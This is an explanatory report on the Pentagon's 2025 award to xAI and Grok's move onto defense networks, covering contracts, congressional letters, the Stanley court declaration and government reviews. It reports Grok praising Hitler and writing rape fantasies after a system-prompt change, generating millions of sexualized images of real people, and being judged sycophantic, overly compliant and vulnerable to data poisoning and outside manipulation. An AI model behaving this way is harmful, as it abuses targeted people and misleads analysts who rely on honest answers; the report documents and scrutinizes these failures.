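# The Pentagon's frontier AI awards to xAI and the move of Grok onto defense networks

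## What did the Pentagon award to xAI in July 2025, and what had Grok just done?

Grok is a chatbot and the family of AI models behind it, made by xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) gave xAI an award worth up to $200 million to develop AI prototypes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in January 2026 that Grok would run on the department's networks, and by September 2026 the department was using it on both classified and unclassified systems. Members of Congress objected from the beginning, largely because Grok had praised Adolf Hitler in public posts six days before the July award.

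xAI was by then also the parent company of X, formerly Twitter, as MediaPost noted in *xAI Announces Grok Chatbot Products For US Government*. Grok has an account on X. Users tag it in a post and it answers in the same thread, where anyone can read the reply. On the government's side the buyer was the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon office whose job is to speed up the military's adoption of data analysis and AI.

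### Four awards and a ceiling

On July 14, 2025, the CDAO announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (*CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies*, 2025). All four companies develop "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Three of the awards were new, while OpenAI's dated from a month earlier and appears in the Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025). The day after that notice, an unnamed CDAO official told DefenseScoop that partnerships with other companies would follow within weeks (*Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for 'frontier AI' projects*).

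The stated purpose of the awards was to develop "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas". Generative AI produces text, images or plans, while an agent also acts on them. In *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*, Breaking Defense explained that a generative model can write a vacation itinerary, while an agent can book the hotel with the traveler's credit card. A workflow is a series of such actions. A military version might take a report of a broken part, check the stock, order a replacement and update the maintenance log, with a person approving some or all of the steps.

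The CDAO did not specify which missions it had in mind. Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* only that the department had earlier expressed interest in intelligence analysis, campaigning, logistics and data collection. The CDAO's 2024 list of candidate uses, which DefenseScoop summarized when OpenAI won its award, ranges from human resources and health records to cyber operations, weapons development, and command and control. According to Breaking Defense, the Pentagon severely restricts but does not ban projects that would let software use lethal force without human authorization.

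All four awards are prototype other transaction agreements. These are flexible contracts outside the standard federal procurement rules, as The Decoder explained in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have landed Pentagon contracts*, and the Pentagon uses them to test things quickly. Under the governing statute, the department can move from a successful prototype to production without a new competition, provided that it chose the prototype's developer competitively. An OpenAI spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the company's project was "structured to lead into a potential follow-on production agreement".

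The Pentagon announced $800 million in awards across four companies but committed just under $8 million. Most accounts of the awards get this wrong. The $800 million is the combined ceiling, the most that the government may spend under the awards, and the government has no duty to spend it. The smaller figure is the combined obligation, the sum that the department has legally set aside to pay. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists an obligation of $1,999,998 for each of the new awards, or one percent of the ceiling. OpenAI had received the same amount in June, as Breaking Defense (2025) noted at the time. The rest of the money depended on options that the Pentagon could choose not to exercise.

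OpenAI's agreement gives some idea of what happened next. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, an entry in a commercial database of federal contracts, still showed about $2.0 million recorded against the agreement at the end of March 2026, more than nine months after the award. The potential end date had moved to June 2027, and the potential value, reported as $200 million, had risen by one dollar. The Pentagon may well have paid OpenAI through other contracts, which this entry would not cover.

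xAI's award is harder to trace because the department's July 14 notice does not name the company. The notice lists Anthropic, Google Public Sector and a San Francisco firm, AIQ Phase LLC, on identical terms. The CDAO announced three new awards that day, to Anthropic, Google and xAI, so AIQ Phase appears, by elimination, to hold xAI's. The agreement numbers support this inference, since those for OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and AIQ Phase are consecutive. However, HigherGov's *AIQ Phase* describes a Wyoming company founded in May 2024 and gives no link to xAI. If the inference is right, xAI's award came with $1,999,998, and according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590015* the sum was no larger in mid-August 2025.

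xAI announced the award on the same day as a new product line, Grok for Government. Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*, reported that the company planned custom models for national security customers, versions for classified environments, and support from engineers with security clearances. xAI had also joined the purchasing schedule of the General Services Administration, the government's central buying agency, so that any federal office could order its products. Critics and journalists often ran these things together and wrote of a $200 million contract to put Grok into military systems. What the July notice describes is narrower, an agreement to develop prototypes with a small first payment. It names no product.

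### What Grok posted on July 8

On July 4, 2025, Musk told X users that xAI had "significantly improved" Grok. After an update on July 7, the chatbot praised Hitler in some replies, according to an AFP report in Space War. Grok called itself "MechaHitler", recommended a second Holocaust to neo-Nazi accounts, and singled people out for abuse because of their Jewish surnames. It also wrote graphic rape fantasies about individual X users, with instructions for assaulting them. xAI deleted the posts, apologized and said it had corrected the system, as The Deep Dive reported in *Pentagon Awards $200M AI Contract to Musk's xAI*.

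xAI gave its explanation on July 12, in an apology on Grok's own X account. It blamed a change to code "upstream" of the chatbot, which it described as separate from the underlying language model. The change was live for about 16 hours. During that time, according to xAI, outdated instructions made Grok susceptible to the posts it was answering, extremist ones included. The company singled out lines that told the chatbot not to be afraid of offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post in its reply, and to answer like a human and keep things engaging.

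A few lines of instruction could do this to a chatbot overnight because they are part of the input for every answer. When someone tags Grok, software around the model combines the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the posts in the thread and the user's question into a single long text. The model then writes a plausible continuation. Training fixes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that turn input text into output text, and changing them substantially takes a lot of computing. But the operator can edit a line of the system prompt without touching the weights, and every later answer can come out differently.

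On July 8, Grok's instructions and the posts made each other worse. Telling a chatbot to match a thread's tone is harmless if the thread is about football, but amounts to telling it to write like a neo-Nazi if the thread is full of them. Telling it not to fear giving offense also removes a reason to refuse. Grok's replies then became part of the thread and could be included in the input for its next reply.

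xAI's account is plausible, but it does not clear the model itself. Instructions can only bring out behavior that training has left available, and a model with firmer training against hate speech might have refused under the same prompt. There is also a slower route by which posts can shape a chatbot, through the training data. Musk had invited X users to help train Grok, and some of them responded with conspiracy theories and disinformation, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, in *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025). xAI's explanation leaves that route out.

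A copy of Grok on a closed military network need not read posts from X and can run under a different prompt, so the July 8 episode is poor evidence that such a copy would start praising Hitler. It is better evidence about xAI, which had changed a product with a mass audience, evidently without a test that caught the problem, and then left the change running for most of a day. xAI had also had a similar failure in May 2025, when Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company blamed that on an unauthorized edit to the system prompt.

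### How xAI got onto the list

FedScoop noted that Grok for Government came out only days after xAI's formal apology. The CDAO had presumably chosen the company before July 8, so although the timing looks bad, it is weak evidence of how the office made its choice. Evidence from the months before July 8 is better.

NBC News reported on July 22, 2025 that xAI was a late addition to a program that had been in development since the Biden administration. Its main named source was Glenn Parham, a former technical lead for AI at the CDAO. According to The Deep Dive's *Elon Musk's xAI Wins Classified Pentagon Access*, Parham, who left in March 2025, said that no talks with X or xAI had taken place by then. Warren's office quotes a former Pentagon contracting official as saying that xAI's award "came out of nowhere", although the Pentagon had spent months considering other companies. The office also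 cites analysts as saying that xAI lacked the track record that usually leads to such contracts.

Parham was in a position to know and gives specific evidence, but it stops in March. That leaves about four months in which the CDAO could have approached xAI, or xAI the CDAO, in the ordinary way. According to its database entry, AIQ Phase first registered as a federal contractor on July 1, two weeks before the award. This fits a late start, but a company might also register a new entity at that stage simply because it had never needed one. HigherGov's entry for the agreement codes the award as competed under full and open procedures and leaves the number of bidders blank. The code matters for any later move to production, but it does not show who else applied or how the CDAO ranked them.

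Musk's position in government made xAI's late addition a possible scandal. For the first months of 2025 he served in the Trump administration as a special government employee, a temporary status that let him keep his companies, and led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which cut federal contracts and staff. According to Warren's office, the role gave him access to sensitive information on contracting, national security and personnel. He left at the end of May, so if the CDAO began considering xAI after Parham's departure, its first contacts with the company may have come during Musk's last weeks in government.

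Federal law forbids officials, including special government employees, from taking part personally and substantially in matters that affect their own finances. Showing that Musk broke this law would require evidence that he did something, such as talk to the CDAO or take part in a DOGE review that touched the program. Warren's office cites no such act. It argues from the circumstances, not all of which favored Musk in July 2025. He and President Trump had fallen out publicly in June, and Mathews recounted that Trump had threatened to cancel the government contracts of all Musk's companies. But Mathews also noted that xAI had hired Katie Miller, an ally of Musk's from the administration and the wife of Trump's deputy chief of staff Stephen Miller, and that she was promoting the government business online on the day of the award. Another, more ordinary explanation is that the CDAO wanted the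 leading American developers of frontier models, and xAI was one of only a handful.

The department did not say when or why it had added xAI. A representative told Mathews that the department was "excited to work" with xAI and the other companies, and xAI did not reply to her. When The Deep Dive wrote about xAI's classified access, the administration still had not publicly addressed the overlap between Musk's two roles.

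### The letters from Congress

Ten House Democrats, with Laura Friedman and Josh Gottheimer signing first, wrote to Hegseth on July 18. They asked whether the department had independently verified that Musk could not access, modify or influence Grok for Government on his own. They also asked what technical, procedural and contractual safeguards would prevent unauthorized changes to Grok's behavior, and whether any changes needed the department's approval. Finally, they asked whether the department had independently audited Grok since July 8, and whether it could confirm that the causes of the extremist posts would "never reappear" in military use.

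The questions about Musk and about unauthorized changes were good ones. If a short edit to the instructions can transform a chatbot's output, then who can make that edit deserves as much attention as the model, and a buyer can address it in a contract. The demand for a guarantee was weaker, since nobody can honestly promise that a language model will never produce a given kind of text. An audit was a more reasonable request. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, made a similar argument in the institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. She said that military and safety-critical systems have always required an independent assessment of a supplier's claims. She allowed that some research and experimental contracts might do without one, but not awards that the Pentagon itself describes as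 addressing critical national security challenges.

Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts and a long-standing critic of Musk, wrote on September 10 and concentrated on the purchase. She set a deadline of September 24 and asked:

- whether officials had ever discussed the contract with Musk while he was a special government employee;
- whether the contract had gone through a DOGE review;
- what xAI's scope of work was;
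- how the department planned to bring Grok into its operations;
- who would be accountable for operational or security failures that Grok caused.

She also asked how xAI's contract differed from the other three, according to press coverage that her office reposted as *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags*. She saw no sign that the contract limited what data Musk could collect and use about national security or his competitors, and she warned that the government might later find it hard to switch suppliers.

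Answers to her first two questions could show whether the conflict-of-interest charge is more than a suspicion, because both questions are factual and the department must be able to find the answers in its own files. It did not answer them publicly when the letter came out. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department responds to congressional correspondence "directly to the author" (*Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon's 'uniquely troubling' deal with Musk-owned xAI*). xAI did not comment.

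DefenseScoop added that no public contracting records of the deals had appeared online. That was not quite right, because the department had published notices in June and July, but these gave only a few sentences per company and almost no detail about the work. A year later, through a lawsuit, The Intercept (2026) obtained more than 400 pages on the military's contracts with Anthropic and its main competitors under the Freedom of Information Act. According to its article *AI giants work hand in hand with the Pentagon, contracts reveal*, the companies were to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", that is, to predict for the Pentagon what might go wrong with their own future models, a task that bears on the events of July 8. The reason given in the contracts is that frontier labs have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft", a claim Khlaaf told The Intercept she found dubious.

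## What was announced in January 2026, and how far has Grok got onto defense networks?

In September 2025, Senator Warren asked how the Pentagon planned to bring Grok into its operations. The department gave part of the answer on December 22, when it announced an agreement with xAI in *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*. It aimed to add Grok in early 2026 to GenAI.mil, an internal chatbot website it had opened two weeks earlier with a version of Google's Gemini. It said all 3 million of its military and civilian personnel would be able to use Grok at Impact Level 5 (IL5), its approval for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified information. xAI wrote in *Supporting the DOW's mission with AI* (2025) that the department had selected it for "Enterprise AI and Mission Systems", which suggests uses beyond office work.

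The department also promised users "real-time global insights" from X. This was an odd selling point, since xAI had partly blamed Grok's praise of Hitler in July on extremist posts in the model's input. The department did not explain in its announcement how it would filter the X posts that Grok received.

### Hegseth's speech at Starbase

On January 12, 2026, Hegseth spoke at the headquarters of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in Starbase, Texas. He said Grok "will go live later this month" on GenAI.mil, according to Lopez's article *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, from the Pentagon's own news service. He added that the department would "very soon" have "the world's leading AI models on every unclassified and classified network". The agreement for GenAI.mil was already three weeks old, and Hegseth added a launch month and a promise about classified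 networks.

Much of the speech was about speed. Hegseth named Cameron Stanley as the new head of the CDAO and announced a "barrier removal SWAT team" that could waive any requirement not set by statute. He said barriers in areas including "test and evaluation" would now count as operational risks. He may have meant that testing should be faster or that there should be less of it.

Hegseth also redefined "responsible AI" as "objectively truthful" AI that the department uses securely and within the law. "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars," he said. He added that the Pentagon's AI "will not be woke", as Michigan Public reported in *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry*. Musk had marketed Grok as the alternative to "woke AI" from Google and OpenAI. The "woke" remark was about models whose answers lean to one side politically, while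 the remark about fighting wars was about models whose makers restrict what customers may do with them. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, the remark about fighting wars was a jab at Anthropic, which was then negotiating for a ban on using its technology in autonomous weapons or surveillance.

Bloomberg Government, in *Hegseth Slams Risk-Averse Defense Culture in Starbase Visit* (2026), saw the visit as new evidence that Musk was back in favor with the White House after the previous summer's falling-out.

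### The images Grok was making at the time

When Hegseth spoke, Grok was in the middle of another scandal. On December 29, X had introduced a feature that let users alter real photographs with Grok, The Independent reported in an article carried by Newswav. Users needed only a short prompt, such as "put her in a bikini" or "remove her clothes", according to a news report on LexisNexis. They made sexualized pictures of real people without their consent, and some of the pictures appeared to show children.

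Most accounts put the total at about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, a figure that comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, published by The Decoder, reproduces the calculation. CCDH sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had made and, with the help of AI, classed 12,995 of them, or 65 percent, as sexualized. Applying that share to the whole gives 3,002,712. With a sample this large, chance could shift the percentage by less than one point, so the main uncertainty is in what CCDH and its software classed as sexualized.

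Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* also gives an estimate for children of about 23,000, which is much less reliable. That is half a percent of all the images, so it must rest on only about 100 pictures in the sample. Chance alone could move the estimate by a fifth in either direction, and mistakes about who looks like a child could add to the error.

The New York Times (2026) made its own, lower estimate that at least 41 percent of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualized images of women. The two estimates are compatible because the Times covered nine days rather than 11, left out men and children, and called its figure conservative.

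xAI restricted the feature in stages. It limited image generation and editing on X to paying users on January 9 and added technical limits on undressing people on January 14. Hegseth's speech fell between the two dates, and the Pentagon did not immediately respond to questions about Grok's problems. Even after January 14, Engadget noted, the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people in photographs.

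Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. Britain's online safety regulator announced an investigation on the day of the speech, and by January 22 the Times had also reported investigations in India, Malaysia and the United States into whether the images broke local laws. Private lawsuits followed. In a July 31 court filing, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) listed one in federal court in California, two filed in Arkansas that month, and one by a Labour member of the British Parliament. The office also cited a Wired report that SpaceX, in the papers for its stock market listing, had named Grok's "Spicy" mode as a risk to investors.

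The image editor was a consumer feature, and the Pentagon did not list image generation among the functions of the Grok it later launched on GenAI.mil. A military buyer can learn little from the episode about how well Grok summarizes a report, but it does show that xAI, less than six months after the Hitler posts, again released a change to a mass audience and worked out the limits afterward.

### Seven months late on GenAI.mil

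*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Grok went live on GenAI.mil on August 31, 2026, rather than in January, together with ChatGPT. The department gave no reason for the delay when it announced the launch. OpenAI had also been waiting since at least February, when DefenseScoop reported that ChatGPT would join the site. Because both products were late and launched on the same day, the same thing probably delayed them, such as security approval or the work of connecting them to the site. Worries about Grok's behavior may also have contributed, but the timing is not good evidence that they did.

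A February Axios report, *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems*, seems to contradict the August date. Axios wrote that Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT were all available in the military's unclassified systems, but it may have been counting signed agreements, or systems other than GenAI.mil. The department's dated launch announcement is the better source for GenAI.mil.

The product arrived as "Starshield AI's Grok for Government". SpaceX had bought xAI in February and supplies Grok to the Pentagon under the name Starshield AI. According to the Defense Department, users can choose between automatic, fast and expert modes, keep long-running projects, and save "playbooks" that colleagues can reuse. Its examples of suitable work were supply chain management and market research for purchasing staff. The department no longer mentioned live data from X. It may have dropped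 the feature or just left it out of the announcement.

Grok's usage there is unknown. The department said at the launch that GenAI.mil had attracted more than 1.7 million users in nine months, but Gemini had been the only major chatbot on the site for that whole period, so the figure is almost no evidence of how much people use Grok.

GenAI.mil also seems to fall short of the "agentic AI workflows" that the July 2025 awards were supposed to produce. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) cites an unnamed official who said in September that the site had no API, the connection through which other software can call a model. The official could not build agents on it or use it inside an email inbox, and estimated that 20 minutes of work at home with a paid Claude account took four hours on government systems. This is one person's experience,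 and others may have had tools that this official lacked, since the CDAO was teaching sailors to build agents in July.

### Onto the classified networks

Grok's move onto classified systems began later than its move onto unclassified ones, but it was in use there sooner. In February 2026 xAI signed an agreement allowing the military to use Grok on classified systems, a defense official confirmed to Axios. Until then, Anthropic's Claude had been the only model available there. xAI had agreed to let the military use Grok for any lawful purpose. Anthropic was refusing that condition, and the Pentagon was threatening to cut Anthropic off.

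Grok did not go into use as soon as the agreement was signed. Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth on March 15 to object to Grok's access, citing concerns that other federal agencies had reportedly raised. The next day TechCrunch reported, based on Pentagon statements, that the department had "onboarded" Grok but that it was "not yet being used" in a classified setting. This account of the TechCrunch report comes only from Claw Times, a minor site, so the wording may not be exact.

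On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put their technology on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA and the startup Reflection. SpaceX was listed instead of xAI because it now owned Grok. The agreements cover networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, which *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) described as approved for information up to the secret level. The May agreement may have replaced xAI's February one or extended it. Either way, it gave permission, but it isn't evidence that Grok was in use on these networks.

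Evidence of Grok's use comes from Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for intelligence and targeting. Maven combines military data and can pass it to AI models. It originally relied on Claude. In September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that all Maven work had moved off Anthropic's models "months ago". He said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them". Michael was defending the decision to drop Anthropic, which is a reason to discount his praise for the replacements somewhat. He praised Grok only for speed, which matters in targeting but is not evidence of accuracy.

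### The Stanley declaration

The most detailed public account of Grok's military use comes from a lawsuit about air pollution. xAI runs gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, to power the data centers behind Grok. On April 14, 2026, the civil rights group NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech over 27 of the turbines. They argue that the companies needed permits under the federal Clean Air Act, and they want the court to stop the turbines until xAI gets them and to impose penalties of $124,426 per day of violation. Mississippi's environmental regulator had decided that the turbines did not need permits.

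The Clean Air Act lets private groups sue polluters and lets the federal government join their suits. On June 15, the U.S. Department of Justice asked to join this suit and have it dismissed, in *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026). It argued that the Act gives the government the leading role in enforcement, so a private group cannot continue a suit that the government opposes. It added that any other reading would raise constitutional doubts, because enforcing federal law is the president's job. The department said the government opposed this suit because cutting the turbines' power would damage national security, and it attached a sworn declaration by Stanley, who by then headed the CDAO.

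Stanley called Grok's continued operation "a matter of paramount national security" and described Grok as one of only three models suitable for critical operations on both secret and top-secret networks. According to C4ISRNET, he wrote that the Pentagon uses the "Grok Gov Model" in Maven for "targeting, intelligence, readiness, and recruitment". He added that Maven's users process nearly two billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day on the top-secret network, or about 1.5 billion words. He did not say how many of those tokens Grok processed, and feeding long documents into a model raises the count quickly.

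Stanley's most striking claim concerns Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. He wrote that US forces had sent "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets" within 96 hours, which is about 21 targets an hour. He presented this as evidence of the "greatly increased operational efficiency made possible by the Grok Gov Model".

The Justice Department wrote in its brief that Grok, working through Maven, "enabled" the strikes, but it quoted Stanley's declaration only from the verb onward and supplied Grok as the subject itself. Arab News, in *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, quoted the declaration with Maven as the subject. Maven is a large system that handles maps, sensor data and target lists, and a language model is one component of it. Stanley did go on to credit Grok with the gain in efficiency, so the brief's link between Grok and the strikes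 has some basis, but it is stronger than the one he made. Some of the press coverage repeated the brief's version.

Stanley did not explain what Grok's task was. A language model in Maven might summarize intelligence reports, translate intercepted messages, answer questions about a target, or help choose and rank targets. Summarizing a report for an analyst to read is very different from proposing what to bomb, and "targeting" could mean either. Stanley also did not say who checked Grok's output, how often it was wrong, or how many targets the same staff could have handled without it. The number of targets per hour measures how fast the campaign moved, but not whether the targets were the right ones.

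The campaign began on February 28, so its first 96 hours ended around March 4, nearly two weeks before the report that Grok was not yet in use on classified systems. If both accounts are accurate, Grok cannot have been used inside classified Maven to help with those strikes.

The accounts may differ because the Pentagon gave TechCrunch outdated information, or because it meant general use and left out a trial in Maven. Alternatively, Stanley may have credited Grok, which Maven was using by June, with a result that Maven achieved mostly with Claude. This last explanation seems more likely, at least in part. Claude had been the only model on the classified systems until February, and defense officials told Axios that month that replacing it would be very difficult. For Grok to have made much difference in the first four days, the department would have had to install it, connect it to Maven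 and get analysts using it within days or weeks of signing with xAI. However, Stanley made his statement under oath, while the March report is secondhand. Grok may well have had some role in the strikes, but the declaration is weak evidence that it had a large one. It is much better evidence that the Pentagon was using Grok in Maven by mid-June.

Stanley's argument about the turbines was also narrower than the strikes suggest. According to C4ISRNET, he warned that xAI would lose capacity to train and develop future versions of Grok. If two other models were suitable for the same networks, as he wrote, losing some of Grok's upgrades would hurt the Pentagon less than "paramount" implies. Laura Thoms of Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP, said the case "isn't about national security" and called the government's motion an attempt to protect wealthy corporations. Her clients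 want the turbines stopped, so she had reasons to play down the security argument. The company also had a lot at stake, since SpaceX had gone public days before the motion in what Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) called the largest initial public offering in history.

A court might have pressed Stanley on all this, but the Justice Department argued that it should not. In its brief, the department said that the government's reasons for opposing the suit "do not dictate" whether the judge should dismiss it, and that courts are not suited to reviewing such reasons. The government thus put its account of Grok's role in the war on the public record while maintaining that nobody in the case needed to test it.

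In October, Judge Debra Brown allowed the government to join the suit but rejected its claim that it could dismiss the case on its own, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). The Justice Department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking for a declaration that it does have that power, as Moltzen (2026) reported in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*. On October 30, Brown also denied xAI's motion to dismiss, holding that the NAACP had the right to sue and that the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources", according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). Bot Mutiny, a small site, also reported that xAI had told a federal appeals court that the military relies on Grok for targeting, while trying to get the case paused. Brown has not yet decided whether xAI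 broke the law.

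## Who examined Grok before it was approved, and what did they find?

Before a model is used on classified networks like those in Stanley's declaration, there can be separate checks of the company that sells it, the computer system that hosts it, and the model's own behavior. A product can pass one of these checks without anyone having done the others.

### What each check covers

Under ordinary procurement law, a federal contracting officer must find a company "responsible" before giving it a contract, which requires, among other things, a satisfactory record of integrity and business ethics. Officers have wide discretion, but they mostly look for things like fraud, bribery, tax offenses and misconduct on earlier government contracts. A chatbot's praise of Hitler does not fit easily into those categories, although repeated legal violations by the company that made it might.

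The rule did not bind the CDAO in July 2025 because it applies to procurement contracts, not other transaction agreements. The CDAO was free to look into xAI's record anyway, and may have done so. If the Pentagon followed the prototype with an ordinary production contract, the rule would apply to that contract.

The check on the hosting system is about security. Before a cloud service can hold sensitive military data, the Pentagon examines how the operator encrypts the data, controls who can log in, records what users do and keeps military work apart from that of other customers. An official then signs an "authority to operate", accepting whatever risk remains. FedScoop's *Grok-maker xAI gets USDA backing in pursuit of FedRAMP High authorization* reports that FedRAMP High, the civilian counterpart, involves more than 400 security controls and an outside assessment, and can take a couple of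 years. xAI was only starting on it in April 2026, with the Department of Agriculture as its sponsor. This is consistent with Grok's later arrival on GenAI.mil at IL5, because the Pentagon has its own approval process and a vendor can also run its model inside a cloud that already has approval.

IL5 approval concerns who can access the data, and it can be granted without anyone testing the model's responses. A chatbot that praised Hitler in every reply could run on an IL5 system if the encryption and access controls were sound.

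Examiners learn how a model behaves through red teaming, which means using the model and trying to make it fail. The General Services Administration (GSA) developed its own method in 2025. Its staff measured how well models performed, how well they withstood attacks and how readily they produced hate speech, FedScoop reported, and the agency then approved "families" of models. Approving a family saves work, but it would not catch a failure like the one of July 8, which xAI traced to a change in the instructions around the model. At the Pentagon, the CDAO's Responsible AI Division was in charge of red teaming frontier models.

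The Commerce Department also tests frontier models. In May 2026, it announced testing agreements with xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). xAI had already signed its agreement for classified systems in February.

### The GSA approves Grok 4, then warns about it

The GSA had planned to announce a deal with xAI in the summer of 2025, like those it made with OpenAI and Anthropic. The plan fell through after Grok's posts about Hitler, according to a Wired report cited in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. In August the agency launched USAi, a website where federal offices can try out AI models. Grok was not included, and FedScoop reported that xAI's technology was still under review.

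An unnamed GSA official later told FedScoop that the agency's AI safety team had reviewed Grok 3 and Grok 4, tried to reproduce the July posts, tested for systemic bias and looked for the root cause. The GSA's data office then decided that agencies could use Grok 4 within the safety team's guidelines. In September the GSA put Grok 4 and a cheaper version on sale for 42 cents per agency, until March 2027.

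This is the most favorable government review of Grok's behavior on record, but the official gave no scores and did not say what the guidelines were. It is also unclear whether the team could reproduce the posts. If it could not, that would be weak evidence that Grok was safe, because xAI had already removed the instructions it blamed for the posts.

The GSA became more critical of Grok within months. Edward Forst, nominated to run the agency, told senators in October 2025 that he had not been privy to the decision to buy Grok but was open to examining it, FedScoop (2025) reported. On February 27, 2026, four days after Axios reported xAI's agreement with the Pentagon on classified systems, The Wall Street Journal reported that the GSA had concluded in a report that Grok was too easily influenced by biased data or outside meddling, according to The New Republic's summary. Forst's warning reached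 the White House, and Susie Wiles, President Trump's chief of staff, called a senior xAI executive.

Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*, a statement by an advocacy group that wants Grok out of government, adds that GSA officials found the model "overly compliant" and possibly at odds with government ethics standards. Wilkins, in *Government Insiders Concerned by Musk’s Erratic and Sycophantic Grok Being Deployed*, wrote that the GSA considered it too sycophantic. An overly compliant model does things it should refuse to do. Sycophancy, or telling users what they seem to want to hear, is a serious fault in intelligence work. An analyst who suspects that a building is a weapons store and asks Grok whether the evidence supports this needs to be told if it doesn't.

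The GSA's two conclusions can both be true, because a model can be acceptable for drafting memos under certain guidelines and still be easier to manipulate than its rivals. The later tests may also have been harder or covered a newer version. Forst gave his warning after the October hearing, when the GSA was selling Grok 4, so his criticism probably concerns a fairly recent Grok.

xAI replied that it had a separate platform for government customers and that safety fixes were under way, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Clears Musk’s Grok for Classified Use Despite Safety Warnings*, an automated news digest. A separate platform can have its own instructions and filters, and these could remove some of the problems. It would help less with weaknesses that come from training, since the Pentagon's court papers describe the military's version of Grok as derived from the commercial one.

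The GSA had told FedScoop in September that it was "continuously monitoring" the models, and it did not take Grok off the market after its own report. In May, Reuters found Grok still on sale for 42 cents. The Pentagon also went ahead with its May 1 agreement.

### What national security officials had found

The Journal reported that the CDAO turned Grok down under the Biden administration. Glenn Parham, the office's former technical lead, said there had been no talks with xAI by March 2025. These accounts could both be true if the office rejected Grok without approaching the company. The Journal also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's classified systems, completed a classified review in November 2024. The NSA "determined Grok had particular security concerns" that other models did not have, according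 to a passage of the Journal's article that Warren (2026) quoted in her March letter to Hegseth. The New Republic reported that the NSA considered Grok a greater risk than Anthropic's Claude.

The NSA finished its review in November 2024, when xAI's newest model was Grok 2. By the time of the Pentagon's award eight months later, the company had reached Grok 4. Whether the newer model fixed the faults depends on what they were. A better model would not help if, for example, the NSA was worried about how xAI protected its systems. Because the review is classified, outsiders know of it only through the Journal's reporting and cannot tell which kind of concern the NSA had. Still, the NSA is well qualified to judge security, and the CDAO had time before the award to ask xAI about the findings.

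The Journal's most specific technical claim is about data poisoning, which it defined as the corruption of a model's underlying data sets by manipulated, biased or inaccurate data. In this strict sense, an attacker plants material where the developer will collect it for training. Unnamed people who had reviewed Grok for the government said that "recent testing" showed it to be more susceptible than other models, in the words Warren quoted. The worry makes sense for Grok because xAI has trained it partly on X posts, which anyone can write.

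But outsiders can't easily test for this kind of poisoning, because they would have to retrain the model on doctored data and compare the results. They can much more easily slip false statements into documents the model reads while answering and see whether it repeats them. The government's testers may have done something closer to this, which could fairly be called "outside meddling".

Poisoned training data would affect every copy of the model, even one on a perfectly secure closed network, and the Pentagon would have to rely on xAI to find the problem. Poisoned documents are a danger wherever Grok reads material that an enemy can influence, such as foreign news or captured files. The Pentagon can reduce that danger itself by controlling what Grok reads and having people check its output.

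Inside the Pentagon, Matthew Johnson, its chief of responsible AI, circulated memos about Grok's safety problems, the Journal reported. He then stepped down, "in part" because he was concerned that "safety and governance had become an afterthought", according to the Journal article as quoted by Warren. His division led the department's red teaming of frontier models and issued its policy on generative AI, according to *Dr. Matthew Kuan Johnson*, a short biography from the National Cryptologic Foundation. The biography uses the name Department of War, which the administration adopted in September 2025, so he probably left between that month and late February 2026.

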